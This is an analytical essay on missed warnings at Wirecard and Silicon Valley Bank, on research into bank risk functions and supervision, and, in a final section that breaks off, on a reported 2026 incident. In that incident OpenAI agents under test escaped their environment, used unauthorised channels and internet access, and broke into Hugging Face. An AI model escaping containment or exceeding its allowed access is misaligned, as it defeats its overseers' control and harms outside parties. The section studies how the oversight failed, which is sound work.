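Opposition members of the Bundestag inquiry thought that officials had wanted to protect a rare German success in technology. BloombergQuint quotes their criticism of a "longing for a digital national champion". Florian Toncar, the leading liberal member, said that BaFin and the prosecutors had "actively intervened on the wrong side". DW reports that the opposition held Olaf Scholz, then finance minister and a candidate for chancellor, politically responsible for BaFin's failure. An election was only months away, so his opponents had a motive to blame him. It is also hard to prove from files that national pride motivated officials. But the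 criticism fits BaFin's actions, since BaFin was far more willing to trust Wirecard than to trust the company's critics.

### What BaFin could have done

BaFin's main defence was that it was not a criminal investigator. It could not order banks to disclose account information, and it lacked the staff for a forensic audit. KPMG's special audit reportedly cost €10 million and occupied 40 people for six months, while FREP's entire budget for special examinations in 2018 was €400,000. BaFin also said that press articles alone did not give it enough specific evidence to report Wirecard to prosecutors for false accounting, although it had told them about some of the articles.

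ESMA accepted much of this. It agreed that BaFin and FREP might not have had the powers they needed to turn a suspicion into evidence, and it recommended letting them question outsiders. It did not check whether BaFin had read German law correctly, and it said that wider powers might still not have exposed the fraud before June 2020.

But it also found that BaFin could have requested examinations of Wirecard between 2016 and 2018, and that BaFin and FREP should have looked into the partner business months before October 2019. BaFin rejected the first criticism because FREP had told it in writing that the allegations were already part of its review. This reply shows that the two checks were no longer independent. BaFin relied on FREP, which relied on documents from Wirecard and, from October 2019, also waited for KPMG. The failure was mainly at the third of the five steps in catching a problem,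 because the authorities saw the warnings but never tested whether they were true. ESMA gave persistent journalists much of the credit for the discovery, and studies of corporate fraud suggest that it is not unusual for journalists to uncover it.

### Reforms, penalties and the trial

In April 2021 a government witness told the Bundestag committee that Germany's "laws, rules and institutions" had been unable to prevent the fraud, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Endgültiges Stenografisches Protokoll 19/42* (2021). A law passed that year ended FREP's role and made BaFin solely responsible for examining listed companies' accounts from 2022. It also gave BaFin wider powers to search premises and demand information. BaFin can now ask a bank whether a balance exists, though its staff must still be suspicious enough to do so. The law also restricted trading by BaFin's staff and required listed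 companies to change auditors at least every ten years. BaFin's president lost his job, and Mark Branson, the head of the Swiss regulator FINMA, replaced him.

In April 2023 Germany's auditor oversight body fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other firms of public interest. It also fined five individual auditors.

The criminal trial of Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, and two other managers began in Munich in December 2022. One of them, Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran the Dubai business, has confessed and described the company's figures as "synthetic fictions", according to finanzen.at's *ROUNDUP* (2026). Braun says the partner business was real and that Marsalek, who fled in 2020, stole the proceeds with accomplices. finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026) reports that the presiding judge said in September 2026 that the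 court had found no sign that the business existed. No document presented so far proves Braun's involvement beyond doubt, and the chat messages on his phone are missing. In early December the court planned to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, though the judge allowed for further delays, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard* (2026).

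## Silicon Valley Bank, 2023: supervisors who saw the problem and acted late

The officials who supervised Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology start-ups and their investors, had access to its records and staff, whereas BaFin could argue that it lacked the power to look inside Wirecard. Between January 2018 and March 2023, SVB's supervisors carried out more than 40 examinations and reviews and repeatedly told the bank that its risk management was weak. They were still preparing stronger measures when it failed on 10 March 2023.

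The Federal Reserve supervised SVB together with California's state regulator. In a review published seven weeks after the bank failed, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed SVB's executives and directors for mismanagement, but also said its own supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General, 2023), published that September, traces the supervisors' decisions month by month.

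### How safe bonds ruined a bank

SVB's assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, as investors put large sums into start-ups and the start-ups deposited the money there. SVB used much of it to buy US Treasury bonds and government-backed mortgage bonds, many with more than five years to run. These bonds almost never default, but their prices fall when interest rates rise, because buyers can earn more on new bonds.

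If interest rates rise until new bonds pay 4.5%, a buyer will offer only about $76 for a ten-year bond that has a face value of $100 and pays $1.50 a year. At that rate, the ten annual payments are worth about $12 today, and the $100 due in ten years is worth about $64. The same rise in rates takes less than $3 off a one-year bond. The table shows what happens to an imaginary bank with half its money in the ten-year bonds.

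| $ million | Before rates rise | After rates rise |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and short-term loans | 50 | 50 |
| Ten-year bonds at market price | 50 | 38 |
| Owed to depositors | 92 | 92 |
| Left for shareholders | 8 | −4 |

If the depositors stay, the bank can wait ten years and collect the full $50 million. If they all leave, it must sell the bonds, and it will be $4 million short when the last depositors ask for their money. American deposit insurance normally covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so small depositors have no reason to hurry. Anyone with much more than that is safer withdrawing first, even if the bank might survive.

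About 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, roughly twice the industry's share. During 2022 interest rates rose from 0.25% to 4.5%, and the unrealised losses on bonds that SVB meant to hold to maturity grew from $1.3 billion to $15.2 billion. That was almost as much as its equity of $15.5 billion. The rules let SVB leave these losses out of its capital unless it sold the bonds, so its reported capital still looked ample. Meanwhile, new investment in start-ups had slowed, and SVB's customers were spending their deposits.

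On 8 March 2023 SVB's parent company announced that the bank had sold securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and that it planned to raise $2 billion of capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and by the next morning had asked for another $100 billion, together about 85% of SVB's deposits. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March. Its failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion.

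### Inside the bank

At the start of 2022, SVB was partly protected against rising interest rates by hedges, contracts that gain value when rates go up. Its managers expected rates to fall again soon, so they removed the hedges that year, but rates kept rising. The inspector general called this a significant error.

A chief risk officer might have objected, but SVB's managers removed theirs in 2022 because they doubted the officer's experience and qualifications. That may have been the right decision, but it left the bank without a chief risk officer for most of the year before it failed. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, a 2026 analysis by the Harvard law professor Daniel Tarullo, reports the vacancy, drawing on supervisory documents the Federal Reserve released.

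When SVB's models for liquidity and interest-rate risk gave unfavourable results, the bank changed the models' assumptions instead of its investments, much as JPMorgan had switched risk models in 2012. In November 2022 examiners concluded that SVB's interest-rate simulations were unreliable, had given managers a false sense of safety, and had hidden the need to act earlier.

The other internal checks were also weak. Directors had little experience of risk management at large banks and did not press managers about the risk reports they received. Executives' bonuses depended little on fixing weaknesses in risk management. For several years, internal audit failed to test the second line of defence properly.

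### What supervisors found and what they did

Supervisors grade American banks from 1 (best) to 5, overall and on six components, which include management, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. In March 2019 examiners warned SVB that much of its funding came from investment firms whose deposits moved in large and irregular amounts. They issued a finding on liquidity but still graded it 1 because SVB could easily raise cash at the time.

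The table shows how the bank was supervised from 2021 onward, based mainly on the inspector general's account. An urgent finding is one the bank must address immediately. The planned agreement was a memorandum of understanding, a written commitment by the bank to correct its weaknesses.

| Date | What supervisors found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Poor control of technology risks | Issued three urgent findings and told SVB they were pursuing an enforcement action, then decided against it |
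| May 2021 | Growth was outpacing risk management | Issued two findings; kept the grades at 2 overall, 2 for management and 1 for liquidity |
| November 2021 | Basic flaws in liquidity stress tests and emergency funding plans | Proposed a lower liquidity grade and discussed one for management, but deferred the grades for six months |
| January 2022 | The same problems | Told SVB's board that they were urgent |
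| May 2022 | Ineffective board, risk management and internal audit | Issued three urgent findings |
| June 2022 | Among the highest unrealised losses of any bank | Surveillance staff in Washington put SVB's parent on a watch list |
| August 2022 | Poor governance | Lowered the overall and management grades to 3 and liquidity to 2; planned an agreement |
| September 2022 | SVB was "not well managed" | Restricted some acquisitions and told the parent to agree to corrections |
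| November 2022 | Unreliable interest-rate simulations | Told SVB to fix them; planned to lower the market risk grade from 2 to 3 in early 2023 |
| December 2022 | Internal audit below expectations on four of eight points | Reported the results to SVB |
| January and February 2023 | Unrealised losses had reached 110% of capital by September 2022 | Discussed the new grades, which they had not issued by 10 March; briefed the Federal Reserve's governors |

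When SVB failed, it still had an overall grade of 3, which by definition means that a bank is unlikely to fail. It had grades of 2, meaning satisfactory, for both liquidity and market risk.

The delays were long compared with the speed of the losses:

| Weakness | Noticed | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management of risk | February 2021, when officials first considered a lower grade | Lower grade in August 2022 | 18 months |
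| Liquidity planning | November 2021 report | Lower grade in August 2022 | 9 months |
| Governance | May 2022 report | Planned agreement, not issued before the failure | More than 9 months |
| Losses from rising rates | June 2022 surveillance report | Finding on the simulations in November 2022; lower grade not issued | 5 months to the finding |

Supervisors delayed lowering SVB's grade at the end of 2021, when fixing the problem would have cost the bank least. Unrealised losses on all its securities were then about $1.6 billion, so it could have sold or hedged its long bonds at a cost it could bear. A year later the losses were $17.7 billion. A lower grade in late 2021 would have been based on liquidity planning and governance, and it would not have required SVB to sell anything. But it might have made managers more cautious before they removed the hedges.

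The last of the five steps in a catch failed for SVB's governance weaknesses. Examiners noticed the weaknesses, understood them and reported them to people who could act, but those people waited. On interest rates, the third step failed. The surveillance staff warned that banks like SVB might have to sell their bonds at a large loss if depositors left. Two months later, SVB's examiners wrote to the bank that its large holdings of cash and government-backed bonds partly offset the risks of its rapid growth.

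### Why it took so long

The Federal Reserve supervised banks with less than $100 billion of assets through one section and larger banks through another. While SVB was in the smaller group, only three or four examiners worked on it regularly. Their recommended hours came from a formula designed for much smaller community banks. For 2019 the recommended total was 4,870 hours, including 3,920 for credit and 50 for liquidity. The examiners spent more time than recommended, but their total fell from 7,919 hours in 2019 to 6,872 in 2020, when SVB's assets passed $100 billion. That year supervisors also cancelled five planned examinations of SVB, because technology companies seemed less exposed to the pandemic than hotels and restaurants.

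SVB formally joined the larger group in mid-2021. The San Francisco Fed had asked for 12 more examiners in March. Fed officials in Washington approved six positions in May and the other six in June for the following year's budget, and the new team was not complete until August 2022. No bank had made this transition under the current system, and the supervisors had no instructions for it. They also didn't want to seem to be applying the stricter rules for large banks before those rules legally applied to SVB.

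The new team wanted to lower grades that the old team had issued only four months earlier, and officials decided that this needed more evidence. They had reason to be cautious, since a bank can fairly object if its grade drops sharply when only the examiners have changed. The extra work also produced the three urgent findings of May 2022. But the old grades partly reflected too few examination hours and too little experience with large banks, so officials should have given them less weight.

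Several groups also had to take part in each decision. In February 2021, lawyers in Washington would have had to review the planned agreement on technology risks because SVB had more than $50 billion of assets. Officials in San Francisco, in Washington and at the state regulator discussed the agreement and chose to monitor SVB's progress instead. Supervisors from across the Federal Reserve System discussed later grades in meetings. These meetings help keep grades consistent between banks, but they also let anyone with doubts ask for more work. Tarullo says the public record doesn't show how much of the delay came from patient examiners and how much from demanding superiors.

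A 2018 law also affected how closely supervisors watched SVB. It raised the asset threshold for automatically applying stricter standards from $50 billion to $250 billion, and let the Federal Reserve choose to apply them to banks with at least $100 billion. SVB had been preparing to move to the large-bank section as its assets passed $50 billion, but the change kept it with the small team for about three more years. One Federal Reserve official told the inspector general that its board took the law as a message to reduce the burden of both rules and supervision.

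### Weak rules or the wrong focus

The Federal Reserve's review, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, put much of the blame on the lighter rules and a change of culture. According to KQED, a Californian broadcaster, the review argued that rule changes in 2019 and less assertive policing let SVB's problems fester. But the review also said that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure, though they would probably have made SVB more resilient (quoted in Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023).

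The claim about culture is harder to test. The blogger bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called the review's conclusions about culture its most interesting and its "most nebulous". Barr had some interest in blaming the earlier policy, because he had succeeded Randal Quarles, who oversaw the 2019 changes. Part of the delay also happened after he took office in July 2022, including the wait for the agreement planned that August. Still, the official's remark about the 2018 law is direct evidence that the message reached supervisors.

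American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* disputed the emphasis on deregulation and pointed to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own rapid interest rate increases. Those increases did cause SVB's bond losses, but every bank faced the same increases, and the share of SVB's assets in bonds it meant to hold to maturity was six times that of its peers.

The inspector general offered a different explanation, which doesn't depend on the 2018 law. The large-bank examiners concentrated on SVB's procedures for managing risk and paid too little attention to its financial condition. They never fully reviewed its interest-rate risk. The team had proposed such a review but gave priority to governance and internal audit. It eventually scheduled the review for May 2023, but the bank failed that March.

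Tarullo reaches a similar view on liquidity. In July 2022 SVB did not hold enough liquid assets to cover the outflows projected by its own stress test. Supervisors apparently accepted the bank's argument that the shortfall was "operational" rather than real, and they took no action.

The earlier team had made the opposite mistake. The inspector general found that it relied on SVB's profits and plentiful cash when grading the bank, and gave too little weight to the flaws in risk management that it kept finding. The later team worked on the bank's procedures while its finances deteriorated, and neither team considered the two problems together in time.

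### Why Tarullo expects more failures

Tarullo first asks what supervision should add when banks already have to follow volumes of detailed rules. Nobody can directly measure a bank's chance of failing the way an environmental regulator can measure a factory's pollution. Banking rules therefore govern things officials can measure, such as how much capital a bank holds against each type of asset.

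A bank can obey these rules and still become riskier than their writers intended. Early international capital rules, for example, required capital for credit lines longer than one year but not for shorter ones, so banks offered many that lasted just under a year. SVB likewise reported capital well above the minimum when it was insolvent at market prices. In Tarullo's view, supervisors exist to find such gaps and restore the level of safety the rules were meant to provide, and should not use their discretion to demand more.

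He thinks supervisors will periodically fail at this even under leaders who want them to be strict. One reason is political, since almost everyone wants banks to lend more in good times. When regulators proposed guidance in 2006 to restrain risky lending on commercial property, members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed in the following years, many after large losses on such loans.

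Supervising banks has also become harder. Adjusted for inflation, the combined assets of the five largest American bank groups more than tripled between 1999 and 2024, and their trading became more complex. The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by only about 50% between 2001 and 2022. Tarullo doubts that the average supervisor of a large bank has the expertise to find risks that the rules miss.

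Excessive strictness is also easier to notice than excessive leniency. A bank that thinks an examiner is too strict can complain to the examiner's superiors or to a member of Congress. If an examiner overlooks a flawed risk model, usually nobody outside the bank knows, and the loss may come years later.

Tarullo's most original argument is that checklists can discourage examiners from looking for new dangers, which is what supervision is most needed for. This can happen even when agency leaders want rigorous supervision. They can't watch what each examiner does, so they set priorities, and over time these become a long list. An examiner who works through the list has done what the leaders asked and has a defence if something goes wrong. An examiner who spends weeks on a worry that isn't on the list may neglect a priority. Superiors may also reject the concern, and a bank that hears of the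 rejection may take the examiner less seriously. The list also encourages examiners to issue findings on trivial matters, so a bank can have good reason to complain of too much supervision while examiners miss a serious risk.

Tarullo says he has asked many supervisors whether they fear being blamed if a bank fails. They generally answered that a failure is unlikely and distant, while the consequences of ignoring their leaders' priorities are immediate, though he admits that his survey is unscientific. The SVB record fits his theory, since examiners who found problems often did not press them, but it fits equally well with leaders signalling that they wanted lighter supervision. He is more sceptical of the popular theory that examiners go easy on banks to get jobs there, because banks have reason to hire the most rigorous people.

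### Tarullo's options for reform

The simplest alternative would be to replace supervision with much higher capital requirements. Tarullo rejects this because banks would lend less, or lending would move to firms outside the rules. He sees some value in setting deadlines for decisions on examiners' requests for stronger action, and in recording who decided. At SVB, deadlines might have shortened the waits of 2021 and 2022. He is less convinced by proposals to pay examiners according to the market price of a bank's shares and debt, since investors don't know what examiners are supposed to uncover.

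After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve created a more ambitious system for the largest banks, in which economists and market specialists work with supervisors and can raise concerns informally. Tarullo thinks it helps, but extending it to thousands of smaller banks would take far more skilled staff than the agencies have.

He considers artificial intelligence the best long-term prospect, though he calls its benefits speculative. A model, which unlike an examiner has no career to protect, would search confidential supervisory information, banks' reports and market data for unusual combinations of risks. Examiners would have to investigate each combination it flagged and record their conclusion, and their superiors would have to record whether they agreed.

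SVB's failure suggests that the records would matter more than the model. The surveillance staff had correctly identified the bank and its problem nine months before it failed, and Tarullo notes that a Federal Reserve model had also pointed to a possible liquidity problem. The examiners didn't follow up. A better model would produce better warnings, but someone would still have to be required to respond to them.

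### The Federal Reserve's changes in 2025 and 2026

In a June 2025 speech, Bowman, who now holds Barr's former post, set out the Federal Reserve's shift in focus from procedures to material financial risks. Guynn and Williams's memorandum came later, in April 2026. The SVB case supports her argument, because SVB's examiners spent 2022 on governance while the bank's losses grew.

In November 2025 the Federal Reserve also changed how it grades large bank holding companies. A company can now count as well managed even if its governance and controls are deficient, provided its capital and liquidity are satisfactory. In August 2022 SVB's parent had acceptable grades for capital and liquidity and a deficient one for governance, so it would probably have counted as well managed under the new system. Supervisors would then have had to base the September 2022 restrictions on the separate grades for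 the bank itself.

Tarullo accepts that examiners have sometimes insisted on one approved method when a bank's own worked as well, but he calls the view that supervision should address only material financial risks "badly misguided". SVB's position at the end of 2021 supports him. Its bonds had lost little value, and its reported capital and liquidity looked strong, so an examiner who had to show a material financial risk would have relied heavily on the flaws in the bank's stress tests and funding plans. The inspector general had recommended that large-bank examiners watch both procedures and financial indicators.

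He also objects to the April memorandum's rule that examiners need specific approval for horizontal reviews, which compare the same practice at several banks. He thinks some limit is reasonable because such reviews can lead examiners to impose one bank's procedures on the others. But the reviews also help reveal a bank that is very different from its peers, as SVB was.

The Federal Reserve is making these changes with fewer people. Tarullo cites an October 2025 Wall Street Journal report that the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision staff by 30%. He also expects more political pressure on the other two federal banking agencies. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss the heads of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and its reasoning probably extends to the heads of those two agencies. The Federal Reserve may be exempt under a decision from the same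 day. Tarullo warns that outsiders may not learn what harm the lighter supervision has done until a market shock causes unexpectedly large losses.

In March 2026 the three banking agencies proposed new capital rules that are generally easier on banks. The rules would also, however, change the provision that lets all but the largest banks leave some unrealised losses on securities out of their capital. A bank would then have to report less capital as those securities fell in value, whether or not examiners had noticed the losses. The change would not stop uninsured depositors from withdrawing their money within a day.

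## What studies of many firms find about risk functions and supervision

Inquiries into firms such as Barings and Silicon Valley Bank mostly record checks that failed, so they can't show how often internal controls or supervisors succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 serious failures begin at banks. If internal controls and supervisors catch 950 of them, 50 become disasters, and if they catch only 500, the other 500 do. In both cases the checks failed in every disaster, so someone who reads five inquiry reports can't tell which catch rate is the true one.

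Studying only collapses also makes it hard to tell which weaknesses caused them and which are common at firms that don't collapse. Staff at Société Générale accepted weak explanations for odd trades, but staff at banks that never had a rogue trader may do the same. To find out whether a weakness matters, researchers have to compare firms that have it with firms that don't.

Simple comparisons can mislead too. Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out that supervisors deliberately give more attention to large, complex or troubled banks. An analyst who ignored this could conclude that supervision makes banks riskier. The better studies therefore use differences in oversight that are unrelated to how risky a bank already was.

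### Banks with stronger risk functions

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk functions of 72 listed American bank holding companies from 1994 to 2009. These companies held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. The score combines six facts, mostly from public filings. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the company has one, whether that person is an executive officer, whether they are among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are whether any independent director on the board's risk committee has financial experience, and whether the committee meets more often than average.

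Ellul and Yerramilli's main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The sample average was 4.7%. Banks whose score was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between banks, had 5.4% lower tail risk the following year, equivalent to an average fall of about 4.4% instead of 4.7%. When each bank was compared only with itself over time, the same rise in score was associated with 13.2% lower tail risk, equivalent to an average fall of about 4.1%. Banks with high scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008.

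These results don't prove that the risk functions made the banks safer. A cautious bank may avoid risky loans and also hire a powerful chief risk officer, and it might have been just as safe without one. The results could also understate how useful risk functions are, because a bank with a large derivatives business has more need of a strong one, and Ellul and Yerramilli found that such banks tended to have higher scores.

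Evidence from 1998 suggests that cautious banks choose strong risk functions. Banks whose shares fell most that year, during Russia's financial crisis, had weaker risk functions than other banks over the following decade. They also didn't strengthen their risk functions any faster than other banks, though they would be expected to if they matched their controls to their risks. A lasting culture of risk-taking would explain both the share price falls and the weak risk functions.

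Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of a culture that never changes, but not the effect of a new chief executive who sells the risky loans and promotes the chief risk officer at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore also predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. They reasoned that a bank's own appetite for risk could not have caused its peers' decisions. Banks with higher predicted scores also had lower tail risk. This evidence is useful, but banks of similar size often have similar businesses and face similar rules, so whatever led the peers to strengthen their risk functions might also have directly affected the bank's risk. Ellul and Yerramilli think that strong risk functions reduce risk and that cautious banks build stronger risk functions, and that the two effects are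 both important in practice and very hard to separate.

It is also unclear which part of the score matters. In comparisons of the same bank over time, neither the chief risk officer's relative pay nor the quality of the board's oversight, tested separately, had a clear link to tail risk. Having a chief risk officer can't have been enough on its own, because every bank in the sample had one by 2008.

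### Whom the chief risk officer reports to

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied the share returns of 372 American banks between July 2007 and December 2008. Banks with a chief risk officer on the executive board did no better than the others. For 85 mostly larger banks, they also had data on whom the officer reported to. Where the officer reported directly to the board of directors, returns were at least 24 percentage points higher than at otherwise similar banks, and where the officer reported to the chief executive, they were at least 28 points lower. These differences are very large, given that the average bank in this group lost 26% of its value.

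The estimated differences in returns are probably too large to take literally. Only seven of the 85 banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. In a group of seven, a single bank with a return 70 percentage points above the rest would raise the average by ten points. The main test also used 16 explanatory variables for only 85 banks. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no valid way to rule out that the results reflect other differences between banks that chose different reporting lines.

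The result is some evidence that a chief executive who wants growth may not pass on warnings, but it is less informative about the two reporting lines that American rules now require at large banks.

Their figures on board risk committees are also suggestive. In the main estimate, having a committee went with a return 30.7 points lower, and each meeting per year with a return 4.8 points higher. A bank with a committee therefore did better than a bank without one only if the committee met more than six times a year. Only about 20 banks had a committee, so the exact number deserves little weight, but a committee that rarely meets may well exist mainly for show.

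Both studies rely heavily on share prices, which are an imperfect guide here because shareholders accept more risk than the public does.

### Large banks in small districts

The Federal Reserve divides the United States into 12 districts, each with its own Reserve Bank, whose staff supervise the bank holding companies based there. The boundaries reflect where banking was important in 1913. As a result, the largest company in the New York district had $2.6 trillion of assets in 2014, while the largest in the St. Louis district had $26 billion. A company with $20 billion would rank among the largest in St. Louis but far lower in New York.

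Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used the division of banking companies into Federal Reserve districts to study supervision. They expected each Reserve Bank's managers to concentrate on the largest companies in their own district, and confidential time records for 2006 to 2014 showed that they did. Roughly the five largest companies in each district received more than twice as many hours of supervision as their size, complexity, performance and supervisory grades would predict.

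Hirtle and her colleagues then matched these companies with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts. The comparison is close to an experiment because a company's rank depends on which other companies happen to share its district. If two companies are otherwise alike in the ways that matter, any difference in their results should come from the extra supervisory attention.

The share of loans that were overdue was roughly 15–25% lower at the top-ranked companies than at their matches. The top-ranked companies also had less volatile earnings and stock returns, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20% more supervisory hours reduced earnings volatility by 9–10%, which protected a company against failure about as well as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital. The version published in the Journal of Finance (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser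 2020) reaches the same conclusions.

The benefit appears mainly in recessions, according to Byambaa, Hirtle and Kovner (2020). This supports Tarullo's warning that the harm from lighter supervision may stay hidden until a market shock.

The main doubt is whether high-ranking banks differ in ways other than supervision. The leading bank in a region may have loyal customers and little competition, and so have more to lose by taking big risks. Hirtle and her colleagues matched banks on their share of local deposits and tried other measures of this advantage, but they concede that it could explain some of the difference. They also could not observe how good the supervision was. The study excludes the very largest banks because they have no match elsewhere, so the result may not apply to a bank like JPMorgan.

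### Two supervisors for almost 500 lenders

In 1983 the regional Federal Home Loan Bank in Little Rock, Arkansas, employed the people who supervised savings and loan associations (S&Ls) in five states. S&Ls took deposits and mostly lent them to home buyers. When the bank moved to Dallas that September, at a few months' notice, 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned. Most of the rest were clerical staff or junior assistants, and two field agents remained to supervise almost 500 S&Ls across 550,000 square miles.

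Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, treat the agency's move to Dallas as a natural experiment, an event that changes one thing for some firms and not for others, much as a researcher would when designing a study. The agency moved because Dallas was easier to reach and Arkansas's politicians had lost the influence to prevent it, not because of any change in local S&Ls. Federally chartered S&Ls faced nearly identical rules everywhere, so the study separates the effect of supervision from that of regulation.

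They subtract the change in the other districts from the change in the affected district. Suppose, with invented numbers, that risky property investments rise from 10% to 16% of assets in the affected district and from 8% to 10% in the others. The estimated effect is six percentage points minus two, or four. The calculation assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the move, and they had followed parallel trends before it.

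The actual effect averaged between 3.5 and 5 percentage points of assets, depending on which other factors Kandrac and Schlusche took into account. By the end of 1985 it had passed 7 points. That was dangerous because S&Ls' net worth by then averaged only about 3.5% of their assets. If an S&L with average net worth had put another 7% of its assets into such investments and lost half of that money, it would have had no net worth left.

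An obvious objection is that Texas, the largest state in the district, was going through an oil boom and bust. Kandrac and Schlusche checked this in several ways:

- They compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, which lay outside the district. Neither state produced much oil, but the Arkansas S&Ls still took more additional risk.
- They left out the Texas S&Ls and got nearly the same result.
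- They looked at similar commercial banks in the same district, which had a different supervisor, and found no such increase.

In early 1986 the national agency borrowed 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks. The extra risk-taking stopped when they arrived, even though they had no previous experience of the S&Ls they were checking. This is perhaps the best evidence that supervision limited risk-taking. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), adds that the loss of oversight made S&Ls more likely to fail. The loss also made failures more expensive, partly because officials took longer to close S&Ls that were already insolvent.

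Kandrac and Schlusche's study shows what happens when supervision almost disappears just after lenders have received permission to make new kinds of loans. It can't show how much a well-staffed agency would gain from another ten examiners. All the affected S&Ls were in one district, so another event that hit only S&Ls there could have contributed, although the study found no sign of one. Kandrac and Schlusche worked at the Federal Reserve Board, and Hirtle and her colleagues worked at the New York Fed. The Federal Reserve has an interest in evidence that supervision works, but a different agency supervised the S&Ls, and independent referees reviewed both studies for leading journals.

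Smaller changes in supervision seem to matter too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017) describes a study of banks whose supervisors closed a nearby field office. The banks then took on more debt relative to their capital, especially where the closure lengthened the supervisors' drive. The researchers think nearby supervisors can more easily learn things that don't appear in financial statements. However, the borrowed team of 1986, which had 250 people, was effective without such local knowledge.

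Rezende and Wu (2014), also cited by Hirtle and her colleagues, compared banks near the cutoff between legally required examination schedules and found that banks examined more often had higher profits and lower loan losses. This gives some reason for concern now that more small American banks are eligible for the longer interval between examinations.

### Examiners who take turns

Having more supervisors helps little if they are lenient. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues (2014) measured how lenient state and federal examiners were when they took turns examining the same American banks. Both apply the same rules, and neither the bank nor the examiners choose whose turn it is. So if a bank's grade falls whenever federal examiners visit and recovers whenever state examiners return, the bank's condition is unlikely to be the reason.

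Federal examiners were consistently stricter. According to Kandrac and Schlusche, the study also showed that banks with a lenient supervisor put off corrections until a stricter one arrived. A warning from a lenient examiner may therefore change little.

The alternation shows that the two groups grade differently, but it doesn't show on its own which grade was right, since strict examiners can also be wrong. Agarwal and his colleagues found no link between leniency and the number of examiners, which seems to conflict with the S&L evidence. Both results can be true if an office needs enough examiners to do its work, but hiring more than that doesn't make it stricter.

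### Who discovers fraud

All these studies measure how much risk banks take, and none counts the failures that a risk manager or examiner caught. Research on fraud comes closer, because investigators can often establish who raised the alarm. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees, journalists and industry regulators were important in detecting fraud, and that detection did not depend mainly on the expected monitors, such as investors, auditors and the SEC. The Wirecard case fits this pattern.

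That sample leaves out every fraud that nobody found. In a later paper, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, the same economists estimated how many there are from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited Enron. Its clients had to find new auditors, and everyone had reason to examine their books closely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this scrutiny exposes fraud at five in every 100 former Andersen clients, while ordinary checks expose it at two in every 100 other companies. If the two groups were equally honest, ordinary checks find at most 40% of frauds, and less than that if the extra scrutiny also missed some. Dyck and his colleagues concluded that most fraud at large companies goes undetected in normal times. Their estimate would overstate undetected fraud if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other companies.

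The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, collects cases of workplace fraud, mainly thefts by employees. In successive editions of its *Report to the Nations*, tips have exposed more of these frauds than any other method, with internal audit well behind and external audit accounting for only a small share. The cases come from fraud examiners who choose to answer a survey, so they leave out thefts that nobody noticed or that companies dealt with quietly.

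Internal audit can be useful even if it discovers a low share of frauds. A company has far more employees than auditors, so employees have more chances to notice something. Auditors also prevent some frauds, which surveys of detected fraud can't count. For example, a clerk who expects someone to compare the bank statement with the ledger may never try to steal. Tips also depend on someone investigating them properly, which Wirecard did not do with its Singapore lawyer's warning.

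## OpenAI, 2026: early signals before the intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI models with some safeguards switched off when the models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen related activity three times in the seven weeks before the intrusion began, but the company did not connect its models to the intrusion until a week after it ended.

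The main account is a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but decided itself what to publish about its employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. The report's dates are therefore better evidence than anything it implies about why people acted as they did.

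The table shows which of the five steps in catching a failure (signal, noticing, understanding, escalation and action) broke down on each date. The last column is an interpretation, because OpenAI rarely explains its staff's decisions. An agent is a copy of a model that uses software tools to work on a task.

| Date | Signal or event | What OpenAI's staff did | Step that broke |
|---|---|---|---|
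| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know what this activity meant | Probably escalation |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about activity on the internal network | Responders trace it to a hacking test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | Understanding and escalation |
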